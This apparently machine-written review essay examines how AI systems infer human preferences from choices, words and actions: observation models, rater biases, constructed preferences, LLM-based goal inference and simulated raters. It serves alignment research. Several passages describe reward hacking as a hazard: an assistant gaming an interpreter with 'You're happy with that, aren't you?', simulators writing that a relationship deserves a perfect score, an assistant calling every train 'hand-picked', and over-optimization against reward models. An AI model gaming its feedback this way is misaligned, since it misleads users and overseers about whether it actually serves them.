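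The theorem poses a practical problem even after a weak assumption rules out explanations nobody believes, such as commuters trying to waste time. For example, a man who has sworn off sugar might order dessert. Either the order or the resolution could be the mistake. Both interpretations treat him as mostly rational, and an assistant that does his shopping has to pick one.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a stronger assumption called *resource rationality*: people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A learner that assumes this can infer a goal from a failed plan, and it gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted related ideas because they seemed extremely hard to carry out and would equate people's goals with evolution's. The second objection seems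 to apply only if one explains biases by the environment in which humans evolved. A learner can assume that thinking takes time and effort without taking a view on evolution. The learner still has to decide whether someone who keeps the default pension plan is sensibly saving effort or making an expensive mistake.

### Learning the errors from data

A system could try to learn human biases from behavior, along with the rewards, instead of being given a list of biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their motivating example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would say that she underestimated the work. A learner that treats all errors as random noise can't distinguish that explanation from one in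 which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

The researchers simulated 12 agents that moved around grid maps in search of rewards. Some gave too much weight to nearby rewards, others misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and half also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how each agent planned, assuming that an agent plans the same way on similar maps. The researchers then ran the network in reverse to infer the rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum reward one could collect by relying on the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 agents.

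| What the learner assumed about the agent's planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67% |
| Boltzmann (better moves are more likely) | 80% |
| Learned first from maps with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than making either of the usual assumptions. But the last two rows differ only in whether the network began by imitating an optimal agent. Starting that way amounts to making the normative assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and without it the method learned almost nothing useful. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason to expect this kind of failure.

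The learned planner also introduced errors of its own. For an optimal agent, inference with an exact planning calculation reached 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the network. The exact calculation made no allowance for biases, yet it also did better than the network on all five biased agents that acted without noise. On two of the noisy agents, however, the exact calculation got less than 10% of the maximum reward. A flexible model of human error can therefore do more harm through its own inaccuracy than the human errors would have done if they had been ignored. Language models carry the same risk.

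Shah and colleagues could calculate these scores only because they had written the agents' rewards. For real people, the nearest equivalent is a task with an agreed goal, such as a game played for money, but even then some players care about fairness or beating the others.

Knowing which bias a person has can make it much easier to infer their rewards accurately. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with different biases and found that when the learner knew about a bias, the bias sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than any differences between the biases did. One simulated person looked no more than four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A learner that assumed Boltzmann choice concluded that the nearby reward was nearly as large as the distant one,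 or larger.

### How wrong can the human model be?

No observation model will be exactly right, so reward learning is practical only if small errors in the model have small consequences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming and one reassuring result about the effects of such errors.

When actions lie on a continuous scale, any data a learner observes could have come from a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. Suppose people set a slider between 0 and 1, and those who want a high value usually set it high. People who want a very low value stop at exactly 0.9137 more often than at any other single point, but this habit covers so narrow a range that it hardly changes their overall pattern. A learner that sees only a setting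 of 0.9137 will infer that the person wanted a high value, when they wanted a low one.

For this to happen, the odd habit has to coincide exactly with the observed data, which is unlikely by accident. Hong and colleagues' second result excludes such cases with a condition on how behavior depends on reward:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's real behavior and the behavior the model assumes under the true reward. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving it halves the upper bound on the squared error in the inferred reward, so incremental improvements to the human model are worthwhile.

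The condition is that behavior must be *strongly log-concave* in the reward. If you plot the logarithm of the probability of a given choice against the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. The curve then has a single peak, so two very different rewards can't both explain the choice well. Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

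Haggling could violate the condition. A shopper who likes a rug a little praises it, but one who badly wants it pretends not to care, to keep the price down. When a shopper seems indifferent, then, they may not want the rug or may want it badly, and a small error in the human model could determine which the learner concludes.

The guarantee also depends on the size of c. In the Boltzmann model for two options, the curvature is b² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A. This is at most b²/4, and so is c, which makes the factor 2/c at least 8 when b = 1 and at least 200 when b = 0.2. The guarantee is therefore almost worthless when b is small, meaning that feedback depends only weakly on what people want.

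Even a useful limit on the error doesn't guarantee the right ranking. In the confident-answer example, tone only shifts the curve sideways, so the condition holds over any limited range of rewards, but the inferred advantage is still off by 1.2.

Hong and colleagues also tested real behavior in Lunar Lander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them and blended it in varying proportions with a near-perfect player. Inferences about where the players were trying to land became more accurate as the imitation model's share of the blend grew. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was one number, the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that a learner with the correct human model could identify the reward, so it doesn't address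 the problem of the commuter.

### What raters miss and what they expect

Xing's paper deals with raters who have too little time or knowledge to notice what matters. It replaces the usual formula with:

log-odds of picking A = d + a × (rA − rB)

Here, a is the rater's attention to the difference that matters, and d is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its tone or position. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers about a medicine. The answers may be equally good, or one may recommend ten times the safe dose without any rater noticing. The standard formula gives both answers the same score in either case. The second case matters more for safety because a reward model can't learn to penalize errors that raters can't see.

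Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, answer A has a true reward of 2, B has 1 and C has 0. At one strength of the effect, the choices look like this:

| Comparison | True difference | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

The standard formula scores B above A because B's advantage over C is easy to see and raises B's score a lot, while A's merits are hard to see and its wins are narrow. More ratings of the same kind won't change this result. When raters are at least somewhat attentive, the number of ratings needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of their attention, so half the attention requires about four times as many ratings. When raters are not attentive at all, their ratings are random, and no number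 of them can show which answer is better.

If uneven attention is common, some real votes should form circles, with X tending to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X, more strongly than chance would produce. No set of scores can fit such a circle. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the data (measured by squared log-odds), versus the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is real but small, and mixing different voters and questions could also produce it. Its small size offers little reassurance, because a consistent bias towards confident answers would produce no circles at all.

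Raters' preferences also depend on how they expect the system to behave. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who trusts the car prefers the short road, and a rater who expects it to swerve prefers the long one. Even if both care equally about time and safety, a learner that ignores their beliefs about the car will infer that the second rater cares more about safety.

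Dandekar and colleagues therefore keep the Boltzmann form but replace the reward with how good each action would be if the system then behaved as the rater expects. To test whether expectations affect ratings, they showed people a video of a simulated car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than the others did (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group).

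The effect was small, and a third group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the other two. The researchers also excluded more than 100 of the 259 participants, mostly for failing quality checks, and analyzed only the answers given with extremely high confidence. So the study shows that such beliefs can shift ratings, but not that the shift is usually large.

The right correction isn't obvious, even in simulation. In a small grid world with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the trained agent made random moves and how often the simulated rater expected it to. When the agent made random moves 30% or 50% of the time, raters who expected that same rate got the best results. But when it made them 10% of the time, raters who expected no random moves got better results than raters who expected 10%.

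### Is there a preference to find?

All these methods assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it and that errors then obscure it. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while they answer. He sides with the baseball umpire in an old joke who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

His best evidence comes from *preference reversals*. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents:

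- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet named a higher price for the riskier one. A reward model trained on these gamblers' choices would score the safer bet higher, while one trained on their prices would score the riskier bet higher.

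The reversals probably happen because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. In a later study, overpricing of the riskier bet accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. Slovic warns against concluding that the price is the error. "Overpriced" there only means too high compared with the person's choices, and the data don't show that the choices are the true preference.

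Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. Better incentives didn't work, but markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually did. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned from the penalties to make up a consistent answer and stick to it.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes a similar argument against economists who try to work out what people would choose without their biases. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted a median of $7.12. The two prices seem inconsistent, since being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12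 is too low.

According to Infante and colleagues, the economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell. They test the idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but Infante and colleagues know of no rule that turns those facts into a single right choice. If there isn't one, SuperReasoner can also go by the display without making a mistake, and there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

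Subtracting 1.2 for a confident tone is the same kind of purification, because it assumes that the rater has a definite opinion about the two answers once the effect of tone is removed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, and that values can conflict without any common scale. For example, someone might have to choose between a democracy in which she risks poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. A single reward number can't represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. On this view, reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, while a general assistant should follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on.

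*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that the assistant can help construct the user's preferences. If it recommends the fast train every day until the user asks for it, her feedback will show that she is satisfied. A measure based only on expressed preferences can't distinguish serving her from having shaped what she wants.

There is still a good case for keeping the concept of a latent preference. Even Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers who pick a more expensive tariff presumably wanted to pay less. Many rating tasks are similar. When a rater has to pick the more accurate of two factual answers, tone is irrelevant to the goal, so it is reasonable to subtract the 1.2. But in a speech or a pep talk, a confident tone may be part of what people want.

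Philosophers have also defended a related view of well-being. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection about inner rational agents and the objection that nobody could reconstruct such preferences in practice. People also do not simply make up their answers afresh each time. On the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, most of the difference between people's answers and the item mean was stable. However, those questions were repeated in the same form, and the gamblers' answers changed with the form of the question.

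A latent preference therefore seems real enough to infer when different ways of asking give the same answer. When the answers differ, the preference seems only partly defined, but an assistant can still work with it. Suppose a person would pay at most $3 for a mug but would not sell hers for less than $7. The assistant can safely buy her one for $2 or sell hers for $10. If somebody offers $5, it should ask her, and her answer may depend on how it words the question.

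## How can a language model link what people say and do to what they want?

An assistant can use a language model in two ways to work out what the commuter on the fast train wants. In *direct reading*, the assistant describes her behavior and asks the model for her goal: "She takes the fast train every day. What matters to her?" In *inversion*, it states a possible goal and asks how likely the behavior is: "She wants to save time. How likely is she to take the fast train?" It repeats the question for each candidate goal, then uses Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a probability for each one. Only inversion uses the language model as an observation model, because direct reading goes straight from behavior to preferences.

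### Asking for the goal

After the impossibility proof, Armstrong argued in the post *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that language models have learned normative assumptions from human writing and can supply them when asked.

He tried this on GPT-3 with both versions of the Kasparov story. When asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win the $700,000 match, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. For the game against his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. The second answer is less impressive because the prompt already included the fact that Kasparov was trying to encourage her.

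The post responds to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against the computer Deep Blue. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but a win can still be a mistake. Armstrong says he has tried to lose to his own daughter and failed because she didn't see the trick he had left open for her.

A commenter got the same sensible answers from text-davinci-003, while the original davinci model gave creative but unhelpful ones. The commenter attributed the difference to training on human feedback. That training may have only taught the model to answer the question, or it may also have taught it the raters' ideas about which behavior counts as a mistake, in which case its answers would depend partly on who the raters were.

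Direct reading has done worse on larger tests. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu et al., 2024) has 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated home, each with two possible answers. GPT-4V, which saw video frames and a text description, got 44.0% right, compared with 93.0% for people. On the questions about goals it got 34.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When someone opened a cupboard and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V usually answered that they wanted something inside it, and it got only 4% of these questions right.

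Goals remained difficult for a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that it answered 93.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 51.5% of those about goals. They then had the model translate each story into a formal language, so that an ordinary program could track where everything was and who had seen it. With that record in the prompt, Claude answered 89.0% of the goal questions correctly. Much of its difficulty with goals apparently came from losing track of the facts rather than misunderstanding people.

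Some errors remained even when the facts were correct. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o inferred that she had been looking for chips. Longer reasoning may not fix such errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones on questions about other people's minds, and that some did worse when pushed to reason harder.

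An assistant can also ask the user questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover a user's hidden preferences in conversation, though their success varied a lot by task. The users in that test were also language models.

### Asking about the behavior

The commenter who proposed inversion under Armstrong's post favored it because few texts say that a person did X and therefore wanted Y. Those that do are often wrong or incomplete, because goals are hard to describe. Behavior is easier to describe, so a model should have learned more about what people with a given goal tend to do.

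The last step of the commenter's plan was to train a new system to pursue whichever reward functions fit a person's behavior. This conflicts with the earlier steps because the language model needs a description in words, while training needs a function that can score any outcome. A description such as "she likes to save time" doesn't specify how much a saved minute is worth.

Inversion doesn't get around the impossibility result, because it still relies on a normative assumption. If a model is told that a commuter wants to waste time, it will probably predict that she takes the slow train, because the people in its training text usually act in ways that serve their goals. This rules out the perverse commuter who always picks the worst option by her own standards. The assumption is inside the simulator, where nobody has written it down or can easily inspect it. More varied behavior can settle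 which of several goals a person has, as the commenter hoped, but only if the simulator predicts different behavior for those goals in at least some situations.

Both designs also depend on words, and Armstrong cautioned that a model may write sensibly about "human flourishing" without meaning what we do by those words. One commenter thought this was hardly a problem because language reflects the world. For example, people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals.

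A more serious objection is that another system optimizing for the interpretation could make "Ensure human flourishing" much easier to satisfy by shifting what the words mean. The reply in the thread was that this can happen only if the same system controls the interpreter, but another comment pointed out that a separate system can still fool the interpreter. Suppose an assistant earns a reward whenever the interpreter concludes that the user is satisfied. It could learn to end every message with "You're happy with that, aren't you?", because users would often say yes. Zhou and colleagues' simulators also had no control over their judge, yet they learned to write that a relationship deserved a perfect score.

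### A shopping assistant that keeps a list of goals

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built a working version of inversion called GOOD (Goals for Open-ended Dialogue). They wanted to replace the Boltzmann model because people can be biased or shortsighted, or not even know what they want. GOOD talks to a user who wants groceries or help from a household robot, and each round goes as follows:

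1. The assistant asks a question and the user answers in their own words.
2. For each goal on its list, GOOD tells a language model to role-play as a person with that goal. It then reads off the probability the model gives to the words the user actually said.
3. If none of the goals explains the words well, another prompt asks for new goals. GOOD also removes goals that seem irrelevant or have been the least likely for several rounds.
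4. GOOD scores the revised list and acts on the few most likely goals.

Step 2 requires an open-weight model, in this case Llama 3, because GOOD needs the probabilities of words that the model didn't write itself.

Here is an invented example. The list contains "wants to bake a cake" and "wants to cook pasta", which are equally likely at first, and the user says, "Have we got any icing sugar?" The log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of those exact words, is −6 for the cake and −9 for the pasta. In ordinary terms, the probabilities are 0.25% and 0.012%. Both are tiny because there are so many other things a person could say, but only their ratio matters:

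P(cake | words) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%

The thesis defines the likelihood as the probability of the words under one goal divided by the sum of their probabilities under all the goals on the list. A true likelihood would instead sum to one across everything a person with that goal might say. The difference doesn't affect the result, because the divisor is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule.

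The 95% may still be too high, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, even if the user wants something that isn't on the list, such as meringues. GOOD therefore adds an "unspecified goal", for which the prompt says only to role-play as a human. If the user's words have a log-likelihood of −5 under this goal, its probability is 72%, the cake's falls to 27%, and GOOD looks for new goals. At the start of a conversation, the unspecified goal is the only one on the list.

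A Bayesian learner would normally carry its conclusions from one round to the next. If the user's next remark scored −11 for the cake and −9 for the pasta, the totals would be −17 and −18, leaving the cake ahead at 73%. The algorithm as printed in the thesis ranks the goals only by the likelihoods of the latest remark, which would put the pasta ahead at 88%.

Ma and colleagues first tested the inference step by itself. They took multiple-choice questions with five options, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each option four times, and used the 20 rephrasings as goals. Llama 3 then had to find a goal that matched the original wording of the correct option. The 8-billion-parameter version succeeded in 94.4% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter version in 88.3%. Adding the unspecified goal lowered both figures slightly. But this mostly tests whether a model can match a sentence to its paraphrase, which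 is different from inferring that a shopper who asks for icing sugar wants to bake a cake.

They also ran the full GOOD system on ten shopping tasks and five robot tasks, and compared it with two simpler versions. The first asked a language model which goal on the list was most likely (direct reading). GOOD did significantly better than this version on both kinds of task. The second kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation so far. Human raters saw no significant difference between this version and GOOD, while a language model used as a rater preferred GOOD on the shopping tasks but not on the robot tasks.

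The inversion was better than direct reading at choosing from the list, but it isn't clear that having the list helped. The human ratings came from only 13 evaluations for shopping and 19 for the robot, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The users were also simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which was given a short profile of what they wanted. This made the test easier for the inversion, which assumes that people talk like a language model with a stated goal.

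*BED-LLM* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with such tests. It used Bayesian inference to choose questions about the film tastes of 200 simulated users. Its advantage over simple prompting was clearest when the questions and answers came from models of different families, and a real user differs even more from the model asking the questions.

A list of goals isn't always necessary. *Where and What* (2026), which recommends items that a user can see in a scene, compares two hypotheses for each item, that the user likes it and that the user doesn't. A language model simulates the user's behavior under each hypothesis, and the item's score is the ratio of the two likelihoods. Nobody has to think of the right goal, but the method can only infer preferences about items in the scene.

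### Inferring goals from actions

People also reveal what they want through their actions. Three systems use language models to estimate how likely an action is, given what a person wants and believes. Beliefs matter because someone who wants an apple will open the fridge only if they think there might be one inside.

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models) to answer their own household questions. It turns the video and text into a list of facts and actions, such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "walk towards the kitchen". A small language model, further trained on simulated household activity, then estimates the probability of each action under each hypothesis about the person's goal and belief. BIP-ALM multiplies these probabilities over the whole sequence and picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

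This method handles the kind of question that GPT-4V usually got wrong. Suppose someone opens the fridge, sees an apple and closes the door. The probability of closing it might be 2% for a person who wants an apple and 90% for a person who wants wine. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, closing the door raises the probability that the person wants wine from 50% to about 98%. With a trained version of LLaMA 2, BIP-ALM answered 72% of these questions correctly, compared with 4% for GPT-4V.

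BIP-ALM's designers had to specify by hand what could count as a goal or a belief. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that the system assumes goals and beliefs about where objects are in a home, which limits its use elsewhere. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated this part. Their system uses a language model to propose which mental states are relevant and what values they might take, and to estimate every probability needed. It starts with a simple model of the latest step and adds mental states or earlier steps until the answer is clear enough.

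In one AutoToM example, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and the question is whether the florist knows. AutoToM's first model gave a 50% probability that she did. AutoToM then added her goal and her next action to the model, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and starts arranging those roses probably thinks they are fine. AutoToM favors models that give more certain answers, with a small penalty for complexity, so it may stop at a model that is confident and wrong.

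*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents LAIP, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. In the main test, a person can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on to a room where she can see the Japanese one. It is closed, so she turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. She apparently likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about her tastes, including this one. When asked directly, it gave this hypothesis a probability of 1.2%, or 11.9% with step-by-step reasoning. LAIP uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely each move is under each hypothesis, then does the Bayesian calculation outside the model. This gave the hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and she still turned back, the probability under LAIP was only 0.3%.

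In a second example, Alice's colleague wants to know what food she likes but has seen her choose only four meals. She was ill or had little choice at three of them, and at the fourth she ordered Thai food. Direct reading assigned 62% probability to hypotheses about plain or comfort food and 5% to the two correct ones, about Thai and Indian food. LAIP assigned 37% to the correct two. A meal that almost anyone would have ordered in her situation is about equally likely under every hypothesis, so it hardly changes LAIP's result, whereas a learner that simply counted her meals would get her preferences wrong.

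When the language model had to apply Bayes' rule itself instead of relying on a separate calculation, GPT-4o did about as well, but some weaker models, such as Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly worse. A few lines of code can do this calculation perfectly, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

All three systems have taken the *MMToM-QA* test:

| System and questions | Direct reading | Inversion | People |
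|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM, all questions | 44.0% (GPT-4V) | 76.7% | 93.0% |
| AutoToM, all questions | 44.0% (GPT-4o) | 75.5% | 93.0% |
| LAIP, goal questions, text only | 34.0% (GPT-4) | 67.5% | 74.0% |

AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five such tests, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. Yi and colleagues list a later AutoToM result of 83.0% on the household questions.

Inversion helped these models. But Yi and colleagues reached 88.3% with GPT-4o by keeping better track of the facts and then inferring the goal directly, so part of inversion's gain may come from first turning the story into an orderly list. The two methods could also work together. 27 of the 40 errors that Yi and colleagues examined were errors of reasoning from correct facts, and inversion should prevent at least the one about Karen's chips.

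A larger limitation for learning preferences is that the people in these tests mostly want one thing and pursue it sensibly. The household videos come from a program that plans efficient searches, although Jin and colleagues report that BIP-ALM also worked on 120 questions about avatars that real people controlled. The restaurant test used an ideal observer model in which the person takes the shortest route apart from a 1% chance of a random move. A Boltzmann model would describe such people quite well, and none of these scores measures how well a language model recognizes the systematic errors of real people.

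### Giving the language model a smaller part

Some designs keep the Boltzmann model for actions and use a language model to handle language. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a language model to translate a story into a formal description, then infers goals with an ordinary planner. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) also models speech. Its planner computes what a person with a given goal would do and what they would ask the assistant to do, and a language model estimates how they would phrase the request. This division seems sensible, since language models are strongest at phrasing.

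*Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses the language model only for the prior, the beliefs about a user before they make any choices. The model reads some information about the person and estimates how much they care about each attribute of a product. A standard choice model then updates those estimates after each choice. The advantage is that a bad prior matters less with every choice the user makes, whereas a bad observation model distorts what the assistant learns from each one.

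### What the evaluator thought happened

People can give misleading feedback even when their preferences are clear and they report them honestly, because they may misunderstand what they are judging. In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes mistakenly approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that doesn't account for this mistake will infer that they wanted the hand in front of the ball.

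Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe each behavior by a set of features, such as "works" or "has a security hole", and assume that its value is the sum of the values of its features. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but over the features they believe are present:

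value = sum of (reward for a feature × how far it is present)

rating = sum of (reward for a feature × how far the evaluator believes it is present)

In this invented example, someone rates two programs that both work and both have a security hole:

| Program | What the evaluator noticed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | It works | 5 |
| B | It works and has a security hole | −3 |

A learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs averages the different ratings of two identical programs to 1. If it is also given what the evaluator noticed in each program, it can infer that working adds 5 to a program's value and a security hole subtracts 8. Program A is therefore worth −3, although the evaluator missed its security hole and rated it 5.

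Without program B, a reward of +8 for security holes would fit the ratings as well as −8. Lang and Forré prove that the correct values can be recovered when the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough. In particular, the evaluator has to notice every kind of flaw at least sometimes, and the learner has to know when they did.

Nobody has a list of the features an evaluator thinks in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to have one by introducing *covering*. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any rewards the evaluator might have, some choice of rewards in the substitute gives the same value to every behavior and the same rating to everything the evaluator sees. The substitute can have thousands of features that mean nothing to a human. If it covers the true model and the ratings leave no ambiguity in the substitute, any rewards in it that fit the ratings give every behavior its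 correct value.

A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one. Adding features makes it easier to cover what the evaluator has in mind, but a learner may then need more varied feedback to determine the evaluator's rewards.

One proposal is to take these features from the internal representations of a large language model. When a model processes a program, it produces a long list of numbers, and interpretability research suggests that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of those numbers. The method would need two such lists, one for what really happened and one for what the evaluator thinks happened. The learner finds the weights that best predict the ratings from the list for what the evaluator thinks happened, then applies the same weights to the list for what really happened.

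The second list is the difficult part, and they offer three ways to get it:

- Show the model only what the evaluator saw. This works if the evaluator's problem is missing information, such as a poor camera angle, rather than a lack of skill.
- Tell the model to think about the input like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so.
- Use an earlier version of the model, from before it had finished training, in the hope that it misses the same things as people.

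Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it. A model that imitates a person's answers may not have the person's blind spots in its internal representations. They cite research in which a model's internal state still indicated whether a statement was true even when its output was false. If the second list reflects a security hole that the evaluator missed, the learner will treat the 5 for program A as if the evaluator had known about the hole and approved anyway, which is the error the method was meant to remove.

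It also deals with only one source of error. Lang and Forré assume that a rating accurately reflects how good the evaluator thinks the behavior was, so a thumbs-up given out of politeness would count as approval.

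## What happens when simulated people supply the feedback?

Developers often train and test assistants with simulated people because human feedback is expensive, slow to collect and hard to repeat under the same conditions. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons for building a user simulator at Meta. Stored conversations can only partly replace human feedback because they contain a user's reply to one particular message, and if the assistant in training writes a different message, it needs a new reply. Simulation also spares people from talking to half-trained assistants.

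A simulator's errors matter more when it supplies the feedback than when it only interprets a real person's feedback, because training pushes the assistant toward whatever scores highest. Suppose a simulated traveler likes any train that the assistant calls "hand-picked". If the simulator only interpreted feedback, this flaw would make it misread a few real travelers, but if it supplied the feedback, the assistant would learn to call every train hand-picked.

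### Simulated raters that disagree

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to simulate the people who compare answers for RLHF. Human comparisons cost about $300 per thousand, and simulated ones cost $6. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts because a single prompt was too consistent. For training, they also reversed a quarter of the choices at random. They wanted to reproduce *over-optimization*. As an assistant learns to score higher with a reward model, people like its answers more at first and then less, even as the score keeps rising. Dubois and colleagues saw this decline with human raters and with their noisy simulated ones, but not with one GPT-4 prompt,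 so a developer who relied on that prompt would have trained the assistant for too long.

The likely reason is that inconsistent ratings produce a worse reward model, which has more errors to exploit. To measure inconsistency, Dubois and colleagues compared individual ratings with the majority of three others from the same source. Ratings differed from that majority 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulated raters and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Reversing a quarter of the choices at random turns a 60–40 preference into 55–45, which takes about four times as many comparisons to detect.

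The noisy raters were good for choosing between training methods. The methods ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as with people, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 counting only the models the researchers trained themselves). But the noisy raters were bad for training an assistant that people would use. The table shows how often people preferred each assistant to an older OpenAI model.

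| Source of the training feedback | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated raters | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The right amount of noise therefore depends on the purpose. Predicting how training on human ratings will go requires feedback with human-like inconsistency, but feedback without it is better for training a good assistant.

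Random reversals also average out with enough ratings, but politeness and a preference for confident answers do not. In this study, people and simulated raters both preferred longer answers, and picking the best-scoring of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. A shared bias like this increases agreement between simulated and human raters, so the 65% agreement partly reflects shared mistakes.

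### A test that assumes the choice rule

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their system needed far less human feedback than a standard method. The system kept 100 slightly different estimates of the reward. For each prompt, it wrote 16 answers and requested a comparison of the pair on which the estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as the standard method did with 200,000. The team extrapolates that a million comparisons would match a billion with the standard method.

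The simulated rater that made these comparisons was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human ratings. It scored both answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula (the Boltzmann model for two options) to turn the scores into a probability of preferring each answer, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

The system that learned from these choices assumed the same formula, so its observation model was correct by design. The simulator also scored the finished assistant. If the original human raters had favored a confident tone, the simulator would treat that tone as part of what people want and score the assistant higher for using it. The test therefore can't show how well the method works when the observation model is misspecified.

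Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to human feedback because the simulator is much larger than the model it trains, so its choices are complex, as people's may be. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that simulated tastes are too simple, but it doesn't address how people turn their tastes into choices.

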